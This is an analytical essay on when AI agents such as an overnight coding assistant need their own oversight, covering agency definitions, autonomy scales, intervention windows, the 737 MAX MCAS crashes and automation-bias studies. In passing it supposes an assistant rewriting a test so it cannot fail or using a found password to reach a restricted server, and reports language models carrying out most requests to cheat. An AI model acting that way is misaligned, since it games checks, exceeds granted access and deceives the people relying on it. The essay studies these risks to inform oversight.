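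A thermostat can score higher than the 90% system. It can turn the heating on or off, and its supposed goal is to keep the room near 20 degrees. If it always turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer, it gets the full 0.69 nats for each decision, because MEG measures how well a goal predicts what a system does, and this goal predicts the thermostat's behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues prove that behaviour gets the maximum score whenever it is the single best way to pursue the goal. The rule that produces the behaviour can be as simple as the thermostat's.

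The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any rule without randomness gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to produce exactly the outputs it produces. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. Someone investigating the line-completion tool should instead measure something outside the text, such as whether programmers accept its suggestions. A low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal, because it might be pursuing an outcome that the investigator didn't measure.

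In their experiments in a simple grid world, a perfect player's score for reaching the target fell as the target area grew. More ways of playing do well when the target is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the player was aiming for it. Easy tasks may likewise reveal little about a coding agent's goals. Computing the score also requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, so a supervisor couldn't work it out from the record of an overnight run alone and would need something like a copy of the project to experiment on.

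### Norms of its own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set a much higher standard in *Defining Agency*. They start from the idea, shared by most definitions, that an agent does something by itself according to certain goals or norms, and argue that a genuine agent has to meet three conditions.

The first is individuality, which means the system defines its own boundary with its surroundings. A clock has a boundary only because people find it useful to treat its parts as one thing. The second is interactional asymmetry, which means the system is the source of its activity, even if it doesn't supply the energy. A gliding bird, for example, is carried by the wind but steers with slight movements of its wings. The third is normativity, which means the system regulates its activity by norms. On their account, these norms come from what the system needs to keep itself going.

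*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) illustrates the conditions with a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The bacterium produces its own membrane, its need to survive makes sugar good and poison bad for it, and it moves accordingly. A thermostat has no such stake in the temperature, because its owner chooses the setting and nothing happens to the thermostat if the room stays cold.

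Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail two of the conditions and part of the third. People create and maintain the model, and it is hard to say whether the individual would be the input, the network's operations or the hardware. Its norms also come from outside, because developers choose the training objective and the model isn't at risk if it does badly. Today's coding agents check their own work, but on this account they check it against other people's standards. Models fail the asymmetry condition only in part. A model needs a prompt to start, but its output becomes part of its next input, and developers add memory, planning and tools that let it direct more of what happens next.

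These conditions may identify something important about living things, but they don't help much in deciding what to supervise. The guard dog meets them and the overnight assistant doesn't, yet both need supervision. The conditions also don't clearly separate the assistant at setting 1 from the assistant at setting 4, since it lacks individuality and norms of its own at every setting. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this approach to agency, unlike a definition based on intentions, can show that some systems containing humans are autonomous agents. So a programmer and her assistant might together be an agent even if the assistant alone is not, but that wouldn't settle whether supervising the programmer is enough.

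Barandiaran and Almendros give one reason the strict conditions matter for safety. A system that could create its own norms might accept human commands, but it might also revolt, so they suggest that lacking this kind of agency may be an intended safety feature. They also think that describing language models as agents without intelligence misplaces human agency and responsibility. On their view, the model has no purposes of its own that it could be blamed for, and responsibility stays with people.

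### Where the system ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making some choices, which they call a reference frame. They divide agency into four conditions and argue that each one needs a choice of this kind:

- To find the individual, an observer has to choose a boundary. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick, and the stick may or may not count as part of the person.
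- Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causes the observer includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge.
- To say that a system has a goal, an observer needs a rule for which goals are meaningful. Otherwise a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- To say that a system adapts, an observer has to decide which changes count. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes.

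Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The coding agent is an example, since it passed the causal test when the system was defined as the whole run but failed when it was defined as the fixed model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) explains why it matters so much where the system's boundary is drawn in current agents. In many of them, the learned model only produces text, and separate software turns the text into actions, stores the memory, enforces permissions and determines when to stop. Inspecting only the model would miss much of what determines the agent's behaviour.

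A supervisor has a reason to prefer some boundaries over others, although Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. She wants to know what could cause harm that she wouldn't notice by watching the user. So at setting 4, she should include the model, the software around it and the accounts it can use, but not the sleeping programmer. At setting 2, she might reasonably treat the programmer and the assistant as one system if the programmer actually reads each command. On this approach, whether a system is an agent depends partly on what she decides to supervise, so she can't base that decision on whether it is an agent.

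The term "agent" still has no standard definition, so Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compiled ways of evaluating agents. One 2026 textbook they cite includes network optimisation among an agent's abilities, while a research article from the same year mentions communication with other agents. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". An assistant that picks each command but waits for approval seems to fit Anthropic's definition better than OpenAI's, because it isn't working independently.

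Lassiter and Bent grade systems on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. This is more useful than a single label because a system can score high on goal-directed behaviour and low on autonomy. They also cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. A rule that required oversight for every "agent" would be open to the same confusion, and a company could avoid the rule by choosing a different definition of the word.

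### The user's goal, unwanted means and different goals

Whether a system has a goal matters less than whose goal it pursues and how. Suppose a test fails because of a fault in the login page, and the programmer tells the overnight assistant to fix the fault. The assistant might fix it as she wanted. It might fix it by means she didn't want, such as using a colleague's password it found in a file to get into a restricted server. Or it might pursue a different goal, such as getting the test to pass whether or not the login page works.

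It can be difficult to tell from a system's behaviour whether it pursues an outcome for its own sake or as a means to another. If the assistant rewrites the test so that it can't fail, it may have chosen a bad means to the programmer's goal, or it may have cared only about the test. MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that helps explain the difficulty. When a system can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high on their measure of goal-directedness for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. So if the assistant can affect the programmer's approval only through the test result, its behaviour will look at least as strongly directed at the test result as at her approval.

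A different goal can also stay hidden as long as it leads to the same actions as the user's. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a "true" goal would keep predicting a system's behaviour when conditions change, while a spurious one might predict it only under the conditions already observed. Their measure doesn't yet make this distinction, but Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests an experiment. A supervisor could give the assistant a project in which the test passes even though the login page is broken. If the assistant notices the fault and still stops as soon as the test passes, the goal of passing the test explains its behaviour better than the goal of a working page.

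When an assistant pursues the user's goal by means she would accept, supervising her is enough to learn most of what there is to know about its aims. A manager can read her instruction and judge whether the task is proper. When the assistant uses means she wouldn't accept, the instruction looks harmless even though the steps cause harm, so somebody has to limit what the assistant can access and review what it did. This can happen even if the assistant has exactly the same goal as the user. An assistant with a different goal needs more oversight, because its past good behavior doesn't show what it would do in new conditions. Somebody has to test it in those conditions, and the developer is usually in the best position to do so. The developer is also the natural party to hold responsible for a goal that came from training, though a user who left passwords within the assistant's reach may share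 responsibility for how it used them.

### Oversight without goals, and goals without oversight

A system can need separate oversight without having any goal. An assistant that chose its commands at random would score zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but it would be unsafe to leave it running overnight with access to a customer database. Ordinary mistakes can also make oversight necessary. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a system that bakes a cake with 98% accuracy and still leaves eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a task has 50 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of success, the whole task succeeds in only about 36% of runs. They point out that a person in a conversation with a model can discard its errors, but errors can accumulate when nobody is there to catch them. For systems that only give advice, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists persuasion, badly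 calibrated advice and overreliance among the risks.

Having a goal affects what kind of oversight will work. If a simple script tries to delete the wrong folder, removing its permission to delete files stops it. An agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense changes its behavior when its actions have different effects, so if one way of reaching its goal fails, it may look for another. Its supervisor has to consider what else it could try, including options that nobody meant to leave open.

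But a goal is not enough to make separate oversight necessary. The thermostat gets the maximum score on MEG. A chess program always plays to win, but it can only move pieces on a board. The coding assistant can have the same goal at setting 2, where the programmer approves each command, as at setting 4, where nobody is there to stop a bad one.

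## Choosing and carrying out actions without a human step

Settings 2 and 4 differ in whether a person stands between the assistant's choice of a command and its effects. This suggests another test, under which a system needs its own overseer once it both selects actions and carries them out with no human step in between. The overnight run does both, whereas a navigation app only selects actions and a washing machine only carries out the programme its owner picked.

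An inspector could apply this test by looking at what a system has permission to do, without needing a theory of minds or goals. But a human step can be anything from writing every line to glancing at a log, so the test needs a way to grade these steps.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers worked on machines that act without a human step long before language models. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace this work back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea machines. In its best-known version, the scale runs from the human doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without involving the human. The middle levels are the most relevant here. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited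 time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that automation can take over four different parts of a job: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. A navigation app, for example, does most of the first three, but the driver still carries out the action.

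*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents by the role left to the user. It places code completion at level 1, and the levels for the other settings in the table follow from its descriptions.

| Level and user's role | What the user does | Control the agent must offer | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | No action without a request or approval | Setting 1 |
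| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Either side can hand over control, and both see progress | Setting 2 |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Ways to give detailed feedback | Setting 3, if the programmer keeps steering |
| 4. Approver | Resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions | Requests for approval, on conditions the user can set | Setting 3, if she waits for the agent to ask |
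| 5. Observer | Reads the logs | An emergency off switch | Setting 4 |

Feng and colleagues use "approver" for a user who hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step. A programmer at setting 2 approves every command, but that setting belongs lower on the scale because she can also edit the files herself or take over the task. At setting 3, the second AI model that checks the assistant's actions doesn't lower the level, since it depends only on the user's involvement. Setting 4 is at level 5 while the programmer sleeps. She still has one decision to make in the morning if the run ends in a draft for review, but none if it posts messages in the team's chat.

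Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may ask before each step. An agent's autonomy level therefore doesn't show how much harm it could do. Liu and colleagues nonetheless put every level 5 agent in their highest risk tier, which would include the calculator agent. They also score systems separately on factors such as reversibility and access to other systems, and a single high score is enough for the highest tier. An agent with low autonomy can therefore also be placed in that tier, which is sensible if one mistaken approval could wipe a database.

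An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to define. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no user, then adding more user involvement in each round until it passes. An agent that passes alone gets level 5. This test mixes autonomy with capability, which they wanted to keep separate, because an agent that never asks for help but often fails would miss level 5 even though nobody is checking its work. They also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate. A coding assistant's certificate would have to cover the most autonomous mode that the programmer can switch on.

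### Handing over the means

Delegating the choice of an action is different from delegating its execution, and an experiment suggests that people behave differently when they delegate the choice. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six cents, so they could earn more by lying.

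The first study randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three delegated the reporting to a machine in different ways:

- **Rules.** Participants stated which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Examples.** They chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine. One set was honest, one was sometimes inflated, and one always reported a six.
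- **A goal.** They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

A second study, with 801 people, let those in the delegation groups report for themselves if they preferred. About half chose to delegate.

The two studies had very similar results. About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated, about 75% asked for honesty when they stated rules, about 50% when they chose examples, and only about 15% when they set a goal. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that examples and goals would make cheating easier, because a person can get the machine to lie without explicitly telling it to. They hadn't expected the drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules.

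Part of the gap could come from how the researchers counted honesty, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest and someone who moved it one notch was classed as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead. The stakes were small, since nobody could earn more than 60 cents from the rolls. The machines in these two studies were simple algorithms, so the results don't depend on how capable AI was at the time.

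Programmers type instructions rather than turn a dial. In a further study, 390 people also typed instructions, and by their own account they requested some cheating in about a quarter of them, which is close to the result for rules. They also asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked machines. So typing an instruction doesn't by itself have the effect that the dial had. The effect probably depends largely on what the instruction leaves open. For example, "Get the tests passing by morning" leaves the method as open as the dial did.

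The agents' responses differed more than the requests did. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, depending on the task, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more or less often. But the comparison shows that a manager who replaces a subordinate with software loses someone who might have objected.

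An instruction may set only a target and leave the means open, so a supervisor has to look at what the system did to reach it. She should also look at whether the person who gave the instruction left the means open on purpose. Someone who sets a target expecting the system to cheat is still to blame, even if they never mentioned cheating.

### When advice becomes an act

Rashid (2026), in *From Recommender to Actor*, looks for the point at which a model's output stops being advice and becomes an act. The systems in question look up information, reason about it and call other software, all in one process. Rashid proposes four conditions and puts each as a plain question in a companion essay, *When the Machine Starts to Act*:

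- **Causal efficacy.** Can the system change something outside itself?
- **Autonomy.** Does it choose the means, or does it only follow a precise instruction?
- **Irreversibility.** Would the consequences be hard to undo?
- **Moral salience.** Does the action matter for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust?

A system that meets all four conditions has "delegated executable authority" and is no longer a simple assistant. Ghost text fails the first condition because nothing changes until the programmer accepts it. An overnight assistant that decided to email customers about a security fault would meet all four. Rashid is less afraid of malicious machines than of losing the pause between knowing and acting, when people ask whether they should act at all.

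The co-agency framework, also from 2026, concerns the arrangement around the system rather than the act. *From Fear to Framework* sets out its four dimensions: initiative (who sets a process in motion), decision scope (which decisions people delegate and how consequential they are), oversight (who can monitor, review, intervene or revise), and responsibility attribution (who remains answerable). *Behind the Paper*, by the framework's author, argues that the word "autonomy" can obscure more than it reveals, because a system's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, institutional goals and technical design.

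Rashid's conditions give a verdict, while the co-agency framework gives a description and has no threshold. Each has trouble with some cases.

One case is a recommendation that people almost always follow. Spain's VioGén system scores the risk of repeat violence in domestic abuse cases. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* cites an external audit which found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendation 95% of the time. By Rashid's first condition, the score is only advice, since an officer has to act on it. But if officers nearly always follow it, a score that is too low could leave a victim without protection almost as reliably as an automatic decision would. The co-agency framework handles this better because its oversight dimension includes whether human review is "substantive rather than symbolic". The 95% figure doesn't show whether the officers' review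 is substantive, since they may agree with a good tool for good reasons. To find out, someone would have to compare the scores with what later happened to the victims, which means examining VioGén as well as the officers.

In the opposite case, an automatic action is easy to undo. Suppose the overnight assistant puts the wrong label on a bug report, and a colleague can correct it with one click. The assistant has changed something and chosen how, but the change is minor and reversible, so it doesn't count as an act under Rashid's conditions. That is an odd way to describe a change that no person decided on, but it is a reasonable guide to oversight, because checking a sample of labels each week would probably be enough. The co-agency framework also supports light oversight here, since the decision is narrow and anyone on the team can revise it, but the framework has no rule for drawing a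 conclusion from its four answers.

How easy an action is to undo also depends on when somebody notices it. If the wrong label sends a report of a security hole to a team that doesn't read it for a month, somebody can correct the label with one click, but the response will still be a month late.

### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the start of an action and the point at which nobody can undo it. A person can act as a check on the system only if

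time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the action is irreversible.

Suppose at setting 3 the assistant starts deleting a table of customer records, and the deletion takes 2 seconds. The programmer is watching, but she needs 4 seconds to notice, 5 to decide it is a mistake and 1 to press the interrupt key. That takes 10 seconds, so she is 8 seconds too late. If the software delayed every deletion by 30 seconds, she would have 20 seconds to spare. If the company kept a complete backup for a week, she would have that long to restore the table.

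At setting 4, noticing takes the longest. Suppose the assistant writes to customers at 2am, and the programmer wakes at 7, spends 10 minutes reading the record of the run and needs 1 minute to cancel. She then needs 5 hours and 11 minutes from the time the messages are written to stop them. If they go out at once, she can't. If they wait in a queue until 9am, she has 7 hours, which is enough. But if they are written on a Saturday and she doesn't read the record until Monday, the same queue will send them before she can cancel.

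A delay can be longer than the programmer's average reaction time and still sometimes be too short. Suppose her total reaction time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15 seconds, for an average of 10. With a 12-second delay, she will be too late 30% of the time.

The window explains why someone can be present without being in control. At setting 2 nothing happens until the programmer answers, so she can take as long as she likes, though she may still approve something she shouldn't. At setting 3 she is also present, but she can stop an action only if she reacts faster than the system acts. The off switch that Feng and colleagues require at level 5 has the same limit.

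### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how people can run out of time to intervene even when they are at the controls and trying to do so. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software meant to improve how the aircraft handled while a pilot flew it manually. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the crash, describes what MCAS did.

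MCAS pushed the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. It did this when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on flight 610 that sensor was wrong by 21 degrees.

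KNKT's log lists 21 activations in just over five minutes. None lasted more than about seven seconds, and each time the crew, usually the captain, used the switches to bring the nose back up. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The table shows what followed. A lower setting means the stabiliser pushed the nose further down.

| Seconds | What happened | Stabiliser setting afterwards |
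|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS pushed the nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4, from 5.4 |
| 8 | The first officer corrected for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 15 | MCAS pushed down for about 3 seconds, until he corrected for 1 second | 2.9 |
| 19 | He corrected for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 | MCAS pushed down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 36 | He corrected for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 43 | MCAS pushed down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

Three seconds later the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and the recording ended eight seconds after that.

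The captain had reversed each movement quickly enough, but this did not remove the cause. The crew had to work out that the stabiliser was moving by itself and cut the power to its motor, using two switches beside the thrust levers. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had done this and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 had about six and a half minutes from the start of the 21 activations to the end of the recording. They spent much of that time on a checklist for unreliable airspeed, while air traffic control kept giving them new headings. Their flight manuals and training contained no mention of MCAS.

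On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally stops the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. Boeing also disabled this familiar safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to work against the pilot's pull.

Boeing followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. KNKT found that the assumptions about how crews would respond were wrong. A pilot who reacts to every movement within three seconds may still need minutes to understand why the movements continue.

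Less than five months later, a faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how the crew found it increasingly difficult, and eventually impossible, to oppose MCAS. The official Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, named the repeated nose-down inputs as the probable cause. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, disputed parts of that report and said Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator of the aircraft four months before the crash. If so, this was not enough to prevent a second accident.

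MCAS is a hard case for any test based on selecting actions, because it selected so little. A fixed rule set the size of each movement from the angle and the speed. Under Rashid's second condition, MCAS would count as an assistant because it did not choose its means. It also fits Feng and colleagues' levels poorly, since it neither planned nor asked for anything, and the pilots could override it. But it plainly needed its own monitoring, because nobody could have discovered a faulty sensor by watching the pilots. For deciding what to monitor, whether a system carries out actions without a human step matters more than whether it chooses them, especially when there is little time to intervene.

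The aircraft had a second sensor, and comparing the two would have exposed the fault. Boeing had an alert for disagreement between the sensors, but KNKT found that it didn't work on aircraft without an optional display, which Lion Air had not selected.

KNKT states that its reports are not meant to assign blame, but it criticised the design and certification of MCAS, the maintenance, and the way the two pilots worked together. Judged by the intervention window, responsibility falls first on the people who let the software move the stabiliser and decided what the pilots would know about it, because they determined how much time a crew would need and how much it would have. The pilots' mistakes count too, but nobody had told them about MCAS, so it is hard to blame them for not switching it off.

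## The human veto and automation bias

The crew of flight 610 repeatedly overruled MCAS but ran out of time to find out why it kept acting. When people have enough time, another test is whether the user can overrule the system and does. If so, the system remains an extension of the user. By this test, the coding assistant is an extension at setting 2, where no command runs until the programmer approves it, but not at setting 4, where she is asleep and can't overrule it.

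This test reverses Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement, because the system stays an extension of the user only if she checks it.

A person has an effective veto over a system only if she can stop bad acts and does so often enough to make a difference. Her ability to stop them depends largely on the intervention window. It is harder to establish whether she uses that ability when she should, because counting her refusals isn't enough. If an assistant made no mistakes for a month, a careful programmer would approve every request, and so would one who never read them, but the careful one would be more likely to stop a bad request. Experimenters can test for this by deliberately making a system err and watching how people respond.

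### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss problems the automation failed to flag. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. People make commission errors when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A programmer who approves an assistant's command that deletes the wrong folder makes a commission error. If the assistant's summary leaves out a failing test and she doesn't look for one, she makes an omission error.

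Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid was highly reliable but could be wrong, and that the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave six wrong instructions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed only 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

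Too much faith in the aid doesn't fully explain this. The students underestimated its accuracy, guessing about 82% on average when its instructions were right 94% of the time. The aid also helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. So automation can be worth keeping despite automation bias, but the bias is a reason to doubt that the person using it will catch its mistakes.

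Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. They said afterwards that this warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka also tested some remedies on 144 students. Working in pairs rather than alone made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand reduced commission errors from an average of 3.8 out of 6 to 2.6, but had no effect on omission errors. In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey linked automation bias to how people direct their attention, and concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

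Omission errors are a particular problem for the veto test because a person can only reject what the system shows her. At setting 3, the second AI model selects which of the assistant's actions to block. If it fails to block a harmful one, the programmer has nothing to reject and would have to notice the problem herself.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied commission errors with a chatbot. Participants solved seven puzzles that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

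Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help and were free to ignore its answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. The model's age matters little because the experimenters controlled which answers it gave.

In the first experiment, a third of the 359 participants had no chatbot. The rest opened one for slightly more than half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Participants without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, counting the puzzles for which they never opened it.

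The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because some of those who accepted the tempting answer would have reached it on their own. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm, because it means that some participants who answered wrongly would have been right without the chatbot.

Participants didn't seem to notice when the chatbot was wrong. Those with access to it reported 77% confidence in their answers, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when it gave them more wrong answers. In another of the experiments, participants reported their confidence after every puzzle, and were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been set to give right or wrong answers.

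That experiment, with 450 participants, also tested whether people would check more carefully if they had a reason to. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the other group, but still accepted more than half. Because they received both money and feedback, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. Immediate feedback would be harder to provide at work, where a programmer may not learn for weeks that a command she approved was a mistake.

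Shaw and Nave combined their three experiments and a small online replication, totaling 1,372 participants and 9,593 puzzle attempts. When people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time and rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time. In the remaining 7%, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong, so even a person who distrusts a system may not be able to correct it. People were more likely to follow wrong answers if they trusted AI more and less likely to if they scored higher on a short intelligence test, so the same approval button can provide a much better check with one reviewer than with another.

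Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", but they don't think it is always irrational. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that AI can improve people's judgment in many settings and that the experiments don't give a complete picture of everyday use. The chatbot in the experiments was wrong about half the time, and current models make far fewer mistakes on similar puzzles. Someone who follows a system that is nearly always right may do better than someone who second-guesses it. But a person who does this isn't overseeing the system, and will probably still follow it if it gets something badly wrong.

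### Physicians and wrong diagnoses

The puzzle solvers had no special training and little at stake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group got recommendations without errors, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

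Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the physicians' reasoning. The group given error-free recommendations averaged 85%, and the group given flawed ones averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). First-choice diagnoses were also less accurate in the group given flawed recommendations, at 76% compared with 91%.

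Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result may reflect bad information in general, not automation. A wrong note from a colleague might mislead a physician just as much. The trial can't rule this out, because no group got the same errors from a human source. It also had no group without advice, so part of the 14-point difference may come from good recommendations helping one group rather than bad ones harming the other.

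The objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the veto. Warnings about AI might help if physicians trust computers specifically too much, but if any plausible mistake misleads them, they need better ways to check a diagnosis, whatever its source. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a physician will catch the system's errors just because she is free to reject its advice.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They had 72 AI-trained physicians evaluate six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberately inserted, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgment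 of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The case-by-case rating probably does more than get physicians to pay attention, because it also shows them where to look. This moves part of the checking from the physician to three other AI models. If those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light may make the physician more likely to accept it. A hospital that used such ratings would have added some separate oversight of the system, and would need to know how often the ratings are wrong.

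### Why an approval rate doesn't measure a veto

Outside experiments, nobody has marked the bad requests in advance, so companies may look at how often reviewers approve requests. Suppose an assistant makes 100 requests, 4 of them bad, and the reviewer rejects 3 of the 100. Her approval rate is 97%. The table shows four reviewers with this rate.

| Reviewer | Bad requests she rejects | Good requests she rejects | Share of bad requests she catches |
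|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only bad requests | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Catches one | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| Rejects at random | 0.12 on average | 2.88 on average | 3% on average |
| Rejects only good requests | 0 | 3 | 0% |

The random reviewer rejects 3% of all requests, so on average she also rejects 3% of the bad ones. She lets all four bad requests through about 88% of the time. Her approval rate doesn't distinguish her from the reviewer who stops three of them.

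The algebra shows what is missing. Let b be the share of requests that are bad. Let c be the catch rate, the share of bad requests that the reviewer rejects, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of good requests that she rejects. Then

rejection rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f.

In the example, this becomes 0.03 = 0.04 × c + 0.96 × f, which isn't enough to determine both c and f. If f is zero, c is 75%. If f equals c, both are 3%, and the reviewer is doing no better than chance. A company usually doesn't know b either. If the assistant makes fewer bad requests, the approval rate will usually rise even if the reviewer is no better at catching them.

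So a company has to measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every bad request but be useless. Shaw and Nave could measure both rates in their experiments because they knew which answers were wrong. The table covers only puzzles for which people opened the chatbot.

| Condition | Wrong answers people rejected (catch rate) | Right answers people rejected (false-alarm rate) |
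|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 7% |
| No time limit | 25% | 20% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% |
| No bonus or feedback | 20% | 12% |
| Bonus and feedback | 42% | 8% |

With 30 seconds per puzzle, people rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. Some may have run out of time, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people less selective. But these rates show how someone can reject nearly a third of the answers she sees without providing a useful check.

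The last two rows show that a better reviewer can have a higher approval rate. Suppose people with these rates reviewed the 100 requests. Those without a bonus or feedback would approve about 87 and stop 0.8 of the 4 bad ones on average. Those with a bonus and feedback would approve about 91 and stop 1.7. A manager who looked only at approvals would conclude that the second group was less careful. Both groups might do worse in practice, because these rates come from reviewing a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and people may be less alert when only 4 requests in 100 are bad.

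A company can measure its own reviewers in the same way, by mixing requests it knows to be bad in with the real ones. The planted requests have to resemble the mistakes the company is worried about, and must do no harm if the reviewer approves them. The company also has to plant enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 15 out of 20, her measured catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%.

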